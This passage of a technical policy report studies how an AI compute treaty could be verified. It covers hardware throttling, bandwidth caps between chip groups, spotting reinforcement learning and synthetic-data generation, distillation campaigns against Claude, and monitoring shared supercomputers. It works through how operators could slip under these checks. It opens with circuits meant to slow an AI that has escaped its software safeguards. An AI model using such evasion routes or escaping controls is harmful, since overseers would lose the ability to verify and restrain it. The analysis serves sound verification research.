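A chip could also run at full speed for some jobs and slowly for others. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes circuits that restrict parts of a chip's memory system while it runs. The circuits are meant to slow down an AI system that has escaped its software safeguards, but they could in principle also enforce a treaty.

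They simulated an NVIDIA A100 and varied its shared cache, a pool of fast memory on the chip. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced prefill speed by up to 80% and left decode almost unchanged, because prefill reuses stored data heavily. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced decode speed by 80% and hardly affected prefill. Their proposed controls need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, a negligible addition to a GPU.

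A permanently small cache might therefore hamper training, whose forward pass resembles prefill, and still allow fast text generation. However, Ma and Forzani simulated only inference, and an 80% cut is a fivefold slowdown that would also apply to reading prompts. A verifier could avoid slowing prompts by switching the restriction on only during training, but would first have to detect the training. Ma and Forzani leave detection to others and suggest that the trigger could be a signed message from a trusted authority. They also assume that nobody can alter the circuits, which manufacturers would have to build into new chips.

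### Capping the links between groups

Capping bandwidth restricts what chips can do together, so it also works with chips that operators already own. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed a version called the "fixed set", in which manufacturers would tie a small number of chips closely together and make it hard to connect them to others. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to existing data centers. Chips in a group would keep their fast links to one another, but all traffic in or out of the group would pass through a switch set to a low speed. Cameras and occasional inspections would confirm that the setting hadn't changed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body impose limits of this kind on both bandwidth and delay.

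The cap works because only training requires copies of a model to exchange updates. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the traffic in training and in inference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Each gradient takes two bytes, so a full set is 1.34 × 10¹² bytes. Every group sends one set and receives one set per training step, and a step takes about ten seconds:

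2 × 1.34 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second.

For inference, they assume a group of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second.

Training needs roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second of bandwidth, and inference needs roughly 10⁶. A cap anywhere between the two would allow inference but stop ordinary large-scale training. At 1 MB/s, sending one set of gradients would take more than two weeks.

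Low-communication training narrows the gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for inference. Scher and Thiergart assume that it could cut training traffic 10,000-fold. On that assumption, they calculate that training Llama 3.1 405B in groups of 128 H100 chips would need 13 MB/s in each direction. To slow such a run a hundredfold, they suggest a cap of 125 KB/s, slightly above the 85 KB/s they estimate for inference.

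The same 10,000-fold saving applied to the 671-billion-weight model also leaves about 13 MB/s in each direction, but a 72-chip group now needs 1.4 MB/s for inference. A cap that just allows this would slow low-communication training only about tenfold, and the 125 KB/s cap would cut the group's inference to less than a tenth. Compressing the text could resolve the conflict. Scher and Thiergart think that a token could probably fit into less than one bit, which would bring the group's traffic below 90 KB/s. Without that compression, faster chips have used up most of the margin that Scher and Thiergart counted on. (The figure of 10,000 tokens per chip is the upper end of what Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect, so a less busy service would have more room.)

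An operator could also split the model between groups, so that each group holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculated that under their cap, a very large model divided among 128 groups would train on 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the traffic a hundredfold would raise this to 1,250, still about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training. The cap is therefore much more effective against this method than against rare synchronization.

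### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on two rented machines with two A100 chips each. They fine-tuned two language models across both machines, then ran inference with text, image and video models, and recorded the traffic between the machines.

| Job | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 to 3 GB/s |
| Low-communication training | Almost none, then bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
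| Image generation | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s on average |

The proposed limit of 1 MB/s separates all the training from all the inference in the table. In the low-communication run, the machines synchronized every 500 steps, which reduced total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still flagged the run, because each synchronization was a long burst far above the limit. Because the monitor takes a reading only every 15 seconds and could miss short bursts, a second alarm sounds if more than 2 GB crosses the link in an hour.

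The result confirms that the gap exists on real equipment, but only for one basic form of low-communication training on a model with 8 billion weights. One exchange for such a model is about 16 GB, which would take four and a half hours at 1 MB/s. With the 146-fold compression of the Covenant run, it would take about two minutes, so a hard cap would barely slow the training. This weakness may matter little for a limit on pretraining, because small models seldom use enough computing to reach one. Patel and Singh estimate that Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. The weakness matters more for the limit of 10²³ on post-training.

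The experiment also left out production-scale inference, which may produce more traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list adapter training and reinforcement learning as open questions too, and the next section covers reinforcement learning.

### Training inside one group

A bandwidth cap has no effect on training that stays within a group. At 40% of peak speed, 128 H100 chips deliver about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. They would reach the draft treaty's limit for post-training in about three weeks and its limit for pretraining in seven or eight months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take them about 60 years. Bandwidth caps therefore suit an agreement that restricts only the very largest runs, not one with limits as low as the draft's.

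Smaller groups of chips would help, but they make large models difficult to serve. The draft treaty leaves at most 16 H100 chips unregistered. Together, these have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly less than a 671-billion-weight model's weights take up in 16-bit format, and the chips also need memory to store results. Operators could shrink the weights to 8 bits, but Scher and Thiergart expect inference to be considerably more efficient in groups of around 128 chips.

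The groups also grow more powerful with each generation, and chipmakers release new ones about once a year. A group of 72 chips of the B200 generation matches about 160 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. Google's Ironwood, already on sale, comes in groups of up to 9,216 chips with a combined advertised speed of 42.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Even at a fifth of that speed, one group would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half. Drafters would therefore have to limit a group's total speed instead of its number of chips, and keep that limit fixed as models grow.

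### Who runs the meter

Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their own version as "trivially spoofable", because the software that measures traffic runs on the operator's machines. Chips already count the data that crosses some of their links, but Ansari notes that these counters are accessible through firmware and that designers meant them for debugging, not to resist tampering. A software meter takes engineers a couple of weeks to install and is adequate for a company that wants to show good faith, but it provides little assurance against a government.

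Physical limits are harder to fake because the verifier can inspect a slow switch. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each group of chips in a metal cage to block hidden radio links, and they rate the approach as highly feasible within two years. Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits bandwidth for each tray of chips. Another proposal is to put a tamper-resistant processor beside each chip to control which other chips that chip can exchange data with. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip.

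### What permitted users would lose

Loading a model is the most obvious problem, because at 125 KB/s, moving the weights of Llama 3.1 405B into a group would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would allow full speed for a short period, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a trusted server that checks the weights before passing them on. The full-speed exception should probably cover only incoming data, since groups that train together also have to send updates out.

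The cap would also hinder some inference. The 700 kB/s peaks came from a service that received one image request every two seconds, so a busy image generator would exceed the cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting most groups to text and watching the others more closely. Systems like Trainium3SR, which use different chips for prefill and decode, have to pass the stored results from one to the other. Patel and Singh put those results at 1.3 GB for Llama 3 70B and a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. Sending them over a 1 MB/s link would take more than 20 minutes, so both kinds of chip would have to be in the same group. Experiments on new models and scientific simulations often need fast links across many chips, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither.

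Limiting the data that can leave a data center makes it harder to steal a model's weights, so companies have their own reason to accept slow links at its edge. Anthropic already uses such limits for this purpose. A treaty would need similar limits between groups of chips inside the building, where fast connections are more valuable.

A cap is also easy to remove. This helps if governments later agree that large training runs are safe, and it may make them more willing to sign. But a government that left the treaty could reconnect its chips and start a large run almost immediately, whereas one that owned only inference chips would first have to modify or replace them. Scher and Thiergart consider network limits not permanent enough for an agreement meant to last decades.

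## Handling reinforcement learning, which runs mostly as inference

Bandwidth caps and workload classifiers rely on training chips behaving differently from inference chips. In reinforcement learning, most of the chips in a run may do only inference while a small group updates the weights. To enforce a limit on this kind of training, a verifier has to find the small group or notice that the model on the other chips keeps changing.

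### One cycle on real machines

A cycle begins with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. In the usual arrangement, according to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some chips run the current model on the prompts to generate attempts, a scoring step grades them, and a trainer updates the weights. The trainer calculates how likely the model is to write each attempt, then adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The generating chips load the new weights and start on the next batch.

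Some answers take much more computing to score than others. The software in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) grades mathematics by comparing each answer with a short reference answer. To grade code, it has to run the code, which it does on ordinary processors (CPUs) while the GPUs go on generating. Rahman and Tajdari found that some kinds of disguised training also keep a computer's CPU unusually busy, so a busy CPU is ambiguous evidence.

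Attempts vary greatly in length. When generation and training alternate, training can't start until the slowest attempt finishes, which leaves many chips idle. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most large-scale systems still work this way. Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by training on whichever attempts are ready.

Developers have built asynchronous systems in two different ways. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used asynchronous training for nearly all of the model's reinforcement learning. Generation and training share the same chips, and training interrupts generation once enough attempts have accumulated. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that runs generation and training at the same time on separate pools of chips. The generating chips pause only to install new weights.

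With separate pools, the generators often run a slightly outdated model. *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026) describes a project that sent out new weights while attempts were still in progress and let the generators fall at most two updates behind. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that keeps several versions of the model running at once. Its developers used it on thousands of chips to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, which has about 500 billion weights.

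### How much of the computing is generation

How much of reinforcement learning is inference depends on whether one counts operations or chips. Kryś and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can easily involve 1,000 forward passes for every backward pass. This ratio overstates generation's share of the computing, because each generating pass produces a single token while one backward pass covers a whole attempt. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the model trains once on everything it generates, generation is only a quarter of the FLOP. For generation to reach 80%, the model would have to generate 12 tokens for every one it trains on, which could happen if the trainer discards most attempts.

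Generation takes a larger share of the chips than of the FLOP, because memory speed limits it and most of a generating chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. The results in *DORA* allow a rough estimate. Compared with taking turns, the system made generation up to 8.2 times faster and the whole cycle up to 2.12 times faster. If both figures came from the same run and only generation got faster, the share of time *G* that generation took before satisfies

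*G*/8.2 + (1 − *G*) = 1/2.12,

which gives about 60%. Some of that was time spent waiting for the slowest attempts.

Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training took 20% of DeepSeek-R1's total training compute. Because reinforcement learning was only part of post-training, its share was at most 20% by this estimate. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so it is a poor guide to developers that now run reinforcement learning on thousands of chips.

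### What passes between the groups

When generation and training use separate chips, the generating chips send attempts and their scores to the training chips, which send back new weights. The generating chips never exchange gradients. Kryś and colleagues conclude that thousands of scattered contributors could generate attempts over ordinary internet connections, and they note that a single Apple M3 Ultra computer with 512 GB of memory can run DeepSeek-R1.

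Splitting reinforcement learning this way should also waste less computing than splitting pretraining, because only one group trains the model, so no separate copies drift apart. But generators running outdated versions of the model probably make training somewhat less effective. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model post-trained in a decentralized way, seems to perform worse than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues don't know whether decentralization was the cause.

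The attempts are text, so they look much like the output of any inference service. The weight transfers are a more distinctive sign, because a text service has no reason to load a new model every few minutes. But inside a data center, each transfer is only a short burst. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured at most 1.5 seconds to copy a model with 1.7 billion weights, in runs where a training step took nearly two minutes.

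Compression can make these transfers much smaller, because each update changes few of the weights in the generators' lower-precision copy. The trainer keeps each weight in a 32-bit format, but generators typically use a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighboring values in that format are about 0.00006 apart. The training runs in *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment* used learning rates of at most 0.000002, and the learning rate is roughly the most their optimizer changes a weight in one update. At that maximum rate, only about one in 30 weights of this size would round to a new value.

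*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) therefore proposes sending only the 16-bit values that changed, which still gives the generators an exact copy. The system in *AReaL-DTE* (2026) also sends only changes, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports about 100 times less communication without loss. The saving depends on updates being small. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch for their study of site power, the learning rate peaked at 0.001, high enough to change nearly every stored weight at each update. This kind of compression would therefore save much less communication in pretraining.

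### How far the published tests cover it

None of the main detection experiments included reinforcement learning. Some included jobs that resemble part of it.

| Detector | Training in the tests | Nearest case to reinforcement learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | Supervised training, adapter training, disguised training | Training mixed with inference on one chip | 87% caught when the method was unfamiliar |
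| Gargiulo and Kulp, current probe | Full fine-tuning, adapter training | Training mixed with inference on one chip | At least 99% caught when the method was unfamiliar |
| Kimpson, comparison with declared work | Full fine-tuning, adapter training | Training that takes turns with text generation | All 188 episodes caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues, site power meter | Simulated synchronized training and fine-tuning | A main run with a smaller share of the site's power | Every run caught |
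| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, traffic between machines | Ordinary and low-communication fine-tuning | None | Left to future work |

The single-chip results are encouraging for detecting training under DeepSeek's arrangement, in which every chip spends some of its time training. Suppose each chip trains for a fifth of the day and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flags 87% of the 30-second windows that contain training. Each chip would get about 570 flags a day, compared with 88 for a chip that does only permitted work. If the classifier's errors are reasonably independent, a day is more than enough to tell the two kinds of chip apart.

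Kimpson's test is even closer to this arrangement, since the chip switched between generating text and training. But if an agreement permits some reinforcement learning, the inspectors have to include weight updates in the reference recordings. Kimpson's tests with altered recordings suggest that this may prevent the monitor from detecting other training on the same chip.

With separate pools, the classifiers would correctly label most of the chips as inference, so detecting the training run would depend on the trainers. These should be easier to recognize because they run forward and backward passes for much of the day. However, every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp used contained at least one complete weight update within five seconds. Reinforcement learning can go minutes between updates, and it is unclear how well their probe would work in between.

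A site power meter would probably work less well. A cycle that lasts minutes is far too slow for the tracker, although it might pick up the smaller steps within each update. Kimpson and colleagues tested a main run with a smaller share of the site's power, but they gave the freed power to small training jobs. In reinforcement learning, that power would go to generators, whose power draw fluctuates differently. Kimpson and colleagues also exclude unsynchronized training from the scope of their results.

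The limits on hidden computing that Kimpson and colleagues calculated from total energy may also be too low for chips that generate text. They measured energy per operation on jobs limited by arithmetic speed, and they expect the range to change substantially for jobs limited by memory. A wider range would allow more hidden computing.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the gap between training and inference traffic mainly applies to pretraining that changes all the weights. They leave open whether reinforcement learning could stay under a bandwidth cap and still make a model much more capable.

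### Four groups that generate and one that trains

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning on a model with 70 billion weights. The developer has five groups of 72 B200-generation chips, each group roughly equal to 160 H100s. Four groups generate tokens and one trains. The run lasts 15 days, and the model trains once on each token it generates. The training group works at 40% of full speed and updates the weights every ten minutes.

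| | Four generating groups | One training group |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 288 | 72 |
| Work | Generate 195 billion tokens | Train on the same tokens |
| FLOP | 2.7 × 10²² | 8.2 × 10²² |
| Share of full speed | About 3% | 40% |
| Activity on each chip | Text generation | Forward passes, backward passes and updates |
| Data sent out | About 75 KB/s of text per group | 140 GB of weights per update, or about 1.4 GB compressed |

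The one-fifth of chips used for training do three-quarters of the arithmetic. Whether the run breaks a limit such as the draft treaty's 10²³ FLOP for post-training depends on what the verifier counts. The weight updates alone take 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, within the limit. Including generation, as the rules discussed earlier may require, brings the total to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, over the limit.

An estimate from chip-hours would be much higher than either figure. If the verifier assumed that all five groups ran at 40% of full speed, it would calculate 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly four times the real total, whereas the usual error is a factor of about 1.4. The verifier would need separate utilization figures for generators and trainers, so it would first have to know which chips were doing each job.

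Suppose the developer owns 10,000 chips and declares all five groups as a text service. Inspectors checking chips at random with a detector that recognizes only training would have to check about 320 for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 72 trainers. If the detector could also recognize the 288 generators as part of the run, they would have to check only about 63 for the same chance of finding a chip from the run.

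A bandwidth cap would slow this run but might not stop it. The trainers all fit inside one group, so their gradients never cross a restricted link. The generators also send text at well below the 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. At that limit, uncompressed weights would take almost 39 hours to leave the training group. Compressed weights would take 23 minutes if the generating groups share one copy, or about an hour and a half if each needs its own. With an update every ten minutes, the generators would fall more than two updates behind, somewhat further than the molecule-design project allowed.

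To avoid triggering Sarbakysh and Moskvin's second alarm, for more than 2 GB in an hour, the developer could send compressed weights no more than about once every 42 minutes. Under the stricter cap of 125 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart suggest, each transfer would take about three hours, allowing around 115 over the whole run. The cap is also more effective against larger models. A compressed copy of a model with 671 billion weights is about 13 GB and would take nearly four hours to send even at 1 MB/s.

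Even if the full-speed exception for loading models covers only incoming data, it would remove the bottleneck for the generating groups, which need only incoming weights. The training group would still have to send weights out through a slow link. The trusted server that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest would work better because it would have to approve each new version of the model.

### Checking which model the generators run

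The same principle suggests a way to find the generators, whose chips behave like those of a text service but run a model that keeps changing. If the developer declares a fixed model and the verifier reruns some of the declared prompts on it, the new answers should match the original ones less and less as the updates add up. Each update changes the model so little that the verifier might miss the first few unless its reruns can reproduce the original results exactly.

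Shavit's proposal to save weights at random moments could serve the same purpose if it covered chips doing inference as well as training. Weights saved from a generator would then be as strong evidence of a violation as weights saved from a trainer, because neither would match an approved model.

Honest developers could support these checks without much storage. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* explains that in continuous asynchronous training, each token is tagged with the version of the model that generated it. A verifier could rerun a sample of attempts on the versions the developer names. The example run would produce 2,160 versions, and keeping a full copy of each would take about 300 TB. Saving only the compressed changes between versions would take about 3 TB, and because the compression is lossless, the verifier could rebuild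 any version exactly.

These reruns would show that a declared text service was part of a reinforcement learning run, but the verifier would still need records from the training group to learn how much computing the updates used. The verifier would also need access to the chips that generate the text. If those chips are scattered across small unregistered sites, the verifier may be able to reach only the training chips. A rerun also wouldn't expose an operator that generates text with a permitted, unchanging model and trains another model on it months later.

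## Tracking training data produced by permitted inference

When a permitted model with fixed weights writes text that another model will later learn from, that writing is inference, so every power trace and chip reading from it will look like inference. The training may happen in another country.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared computing followed the rules and checking that there was no undeclared computing. Generating training data can pass both checks. The operator declares a text service, the declared model writes the text, and all chip-hours are accounted for. The text becomes training data only when it is later used for training, and that leaves no trace on the chips that wrote it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-center computing but could after five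 years of serious effort. Even so, they list "data-centric distillation" among the open-ended challenges in evaluating models.

### Text written for pretraining

Adding more web text to pretraining eventually brings diminishing returns, and *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Mentzer and colleagues, 2025) presents synthetic text as a promising way past that limit. The paper came from DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data. DatologyAI later generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large, an open-weight model from the US developer Arcee AI. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), this included about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 0.8 trillion of code. Synthetic text made up about two-fifths of a 20-trillion-token mix, and Arcee trained on 17 trillion tokens of that mix.

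DatologyAI describes the method as rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing text, and reports using clusters of up to 2,048 H100 chips. Arcee then trained the model on 2,048 newer B300 chips, according to the model's download page, Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Preview*. Pretraining took 33 days, Arcee's technology chief told VentureBeat in *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T checkpoint offer rare look*. At its peak, the rephrasing therefore used as many chips as the training did, and they were different chips.

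Trinity Large has about 400 billion weights but uses only 13 billion of them for each token. At six FLOP per weight used, pretraining took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the rephrasing model used as many weights per token, writing 8 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and reading the original pages may have taken a similar amount. A rule that ignored generation would leave out between a seventh and a quarter of the project's computing.

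Customers processed 3.37 trillion tokens with the finished model in its first two months on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. DatologyAI had generated more than twice as much text to train it, so a verifier can't assume that most of a developer's inference serves customers.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation from a teacher model needs much less text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate method that frontier developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can also distill a model by querying it like any other customer, and US developers said in 2026 that Chinese companies had done this on a large scale.

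In February, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models, Moonshot AI had 3.4 million and DeepSeek had 150,000. DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks, so Claude was in effect supplying scores for reinforcement learning. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run a larger campaign, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

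Other campaigns tried to obtain reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its final answer, which developers often hide. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one that began in July, and Downing (2026) reports its size in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Google disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

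| Accused | Disclosed | Exchanges or requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 | About 1,200 |
| Actors linked to Moonshot AI | September 2026 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

Even in the Alibaba case, the average account made only about 13 exchanges a day if the activity lasted the full three months from April to June. Many ordinary customers use a model more than that.

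The accused companies' responsibility is in dispute. Anthropic attributed its February cases with high confidence, based partly on network addresses and request details. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of requests.

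Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. They write that DeepSeek had used GPT-5 by mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. They may mean later versions of the two models. China's Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies distilled US models and says distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

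Billions of tokens over millions of requests is very roughly a thousand tokens per request. At that length, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Trinity Large's pretraining text. But Arcee used only 20 billion tokens for its preview release's instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a pretrained model to follow requests. A campaign of this size could therefore supply most of the text for an important stage of post-training.

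The US administration treats small or authorized distillation as normal and covert distillation at industrial scale as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That distinction is of little use to a treaty that limits capability, because a student model gains as much capability when the teacher model's owner has permitted the distillation.

### A token balance for one site

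A verifier can compare how much text a site generated with how much it delivered to customers. Text that the operator generates only for training has no recipient, so it should appear as a surplus.

Suppose a site has 2,000 chips running a declared model with 70 billion weights for 30 days. Trusted meters show that the chips were busy for 1 million of their 1.44 million chip-hours. Reruns of the declared work show that a busy chip averages 500 generated tokens per second, counting the time it spends reading prompts. The site therefore generated about 1,800 billion tokens. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

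| Entry in the balance | Billion tokens |
|---|---|
| Generated, from busy time and measured speed | 1,800 |
| Answers delivered to customers | 900 |
| Reasoning that customers never saw | 500 |
| Declared testing and staff use | 60 |
| Cancelled and repeated requests | 40 |
| Unexplained | 300 |

The unexplained text is only 2% as much as LLaMA-3 70B trained on, but it is 15 times the size of Arcee's instruction-tuning set. Training a 70-billion-weight model on it once would take about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the draft treaty allows for post-training, so the verifier would have good reason to ask where the text went.

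The surplus depends heavily on the measured speed. It would be 480 billion tokens if the chips generated 550 tokens per second, 120 billion at 450, and zero at about 417. Because a chip's efficiency depends so much on how many requests it handles at once, the rerun has to reproduce the site's load closely. A 10% error in speed would hide a batch of 20 billion tokens, about 1% of the site's output.

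Even a perfect balance would cover only text that nobody received. The operator could train on copies of the 900 billion tokens it delivered and the 500 billion tokens of reasoning without changing any entry. That supply is large. At Trinity's early rate on OpenRouter, customers would use as many tokens in ten months as Arcee trained the model on, though many of those would be prompts and a developer would probably keep only the best conversations. The balance also wouldn't reveal a customer that distills the model, because the 16 billion tokens estimated above would be correctly entered as delivered and would make up less than 2% of this site's deliveries.

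The balance needs only totals, so it could reveal very little about individual customers. But the verifier also has to check that the customers are real and independent of the operator, which requires their names and volumes. A foreign inspector would then learn how heavily particular companies rely on AI. The same disclosure about a government's own departments may be unacceptable.

### Reading a sample of the text

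A verifier can rerun some of the declared inference and check what the prompts asked for. If the logs are complete, this makes text written for training fairly easy to find. In the example, 300 samples drawn at random by token would include part of a 20-billion-token batch about 96% of the time.

Recognizing it is much harder. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The prompt looks harmless alone and becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. The 300 samples would contain about three prompts from the batch, too few to show such a pattern. The verifier would need about 9,000 samples to collect a hundred. Even a clear pattern may be innocent, since large business workloads produce some of the same signals, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of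 Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

This check exposes customers the most because the samples are their questions and the model's answers. A program on the trusted cluster could read the samples and report only a verdict, but customers would have to trust that program with medical records and details of unreleased products. Linking requests across accounts also requires payment and network data, which identify customers even if nobody reads the text.

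Developers already look for these patterns to protect their models, and Anthropic shares what it finds with other AI companies and the authorities. A verifier could use such reports to find customers who distill, but it shouldn't expect a developer to report its own data generation. The US agencies also recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web notes that wrongly suspected customers would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

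### Where the text is stored

Generated text takes up so little space that inspectors are very unlikely to find a hidden copy by searching a building. At four bytes per token, Trinity's 8 trillion synthetic tokens take up about 32 TB, which fits on a few drives, and a 20-billion-token set takes up 80 GB, which fits on a phone.

Inspectors can examine declared storage, including what the operator keeps, for how long, and which programs read it. If a gateway records hashes of the site's traffic, they can also ask about large transfers from the text service to a training cluster. These checks would work best on a company that keeps orderly records and has made an honest mistake about what it may reuse. They wouldn't stop an operator that made a second copy before the text reached the declared store.

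Verification also makes this problem slightly worse. To let inspectors rerun a sample, the operator has to keep prompts and answers that it might otherwise delete, and this archive is itself an organized set of training data. The hypothetical site would add about 7 TB to it each month, not counting prompts. An agreement could require the archive to be encrypted so that neither side can decrypt it alone, but that would not protect any copies made earlier. Customers such as hospitals may have chosen a service because it deletes their data, and they would lose that protection.

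### Counting generation toward a later model

When a developer declares a new model, the verifier can ask where its training text came from and add the computing used to generate that text to the model's training total, as the European Commission's method does for unpublished synthetic data. If the developer had committed to hashes of its generated text, the verifier could look for those hashes in the new model's training data. But developers normally filter, shorten and reformat text before training on it, and any edit changes the hash, so the developer would also have to record every edit.

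When a developer fine-tunes on logged conversations, counting only the compute that generated the ones it trains on seems a reasonable compromise. Generating the 900 billion delivered tokens in the example took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting all of it would put the company over the draft treaty's post-training limit even if it only served customers and then fine-tuned on the logs, while counting none of it would let an operator exclude any generated text by calling it customer traffic. The compromise is more lenient than the European rule for synthetic data, which counts discarded samples, but the company would have generated the other answers anyway.

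The computing used to generate training data is also hard to count when the teacher model belongs to someone else. The student's developer knows how many tokens it received but not how many FLOP each one took, and the teacher's owner would have to reveal its model's size to provide that number. The US agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. A FLOP total that leaves out the teacher's computing is incomplete in the same way.

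Tracing the text also reveals to the verifier which customers' conversations went into the model, which the customers may not know. Tracing works only if the developer declares the model. Otherwise the verifier has to find the training run, which may be very small. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 20 billion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. Sixteen H100 chips, few enough to go unregistered under the treaty, could finish it in about two weeks.

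## Separating AI training from scientific computing on shared supercomputers

A fine-tuning run that needs only 16 chips would hardly stand out on a university or national supercomputer, where hundreds of researchers run climate models, protein simulations and AI experiments on the same GPUs. An agreement that does not restrict scientific computing needs a way to detect large training runs on these machines without requiring researchers to explain every job.

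### One machine, many users

A supercomputer consists of separate computers, called nodes, on a fast network. A user submits a job requesting, for example, eight nodes for twelve hours, and the job waits in a queue until the scheduler finds room. TX-Gaia, a machine at MIT, has 224 nodes with two NVIDIA V100 GPUs each and 480 with only CPUs, according to *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (2022). Summit, a national machine at Oak Ridge that has since closed, had 4,608 nodes with six V100s each, according to *Exascale Deep Learning to Accelerate Cancer Research* (2019).

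TX-Gaia and Summit pose very different risks. A V100 performs roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second at peak. A job using every GPU in TX-Gaia at 40% of that speed would need about a year and a half to reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but under two months to reach the post-training limit of 10²³. Summit would have passed 10²⁴ in about nine days. Its successors are larger: *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 37,000 to 64,000 GPUs for the US machines Aurora, El Capitan and Frontier.

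Operators of scientific supercomputers have records of users' planned work that commercial cloud providers often lack. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) explains that users of open research machines submit a formal application, list the programs they expect to run and sign an agreement. Some users have broken these agreements. In 2014, researchers were caught mining cryptocurrency on a US National Science Foundation machine.

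### Recognizing jobs when nobody is hiding

Copos and Peisert wanted to help administrators catch that kind of abuse. They put one power sensor on a rack of 36 nodes without GPUs and recorded the current 120 times per second while 12 benchmark programs, which imitate common scientific codes, ran 50 times each. They then trained a random forest to identify each program from groups of two-second windows. Ten programs ran long enough to analyze. With one running at a time, the forest identified six well, three of them without errors. It identified a conjugate-gradient solver, a standard method for large systems of equations, only 3% of the time, often confusing it with another program whose power draw was just as flat. Adding other programs' recordings to the signal lowered accuracy, though it stayed at about 93% for one heavy program mixed with ten others.

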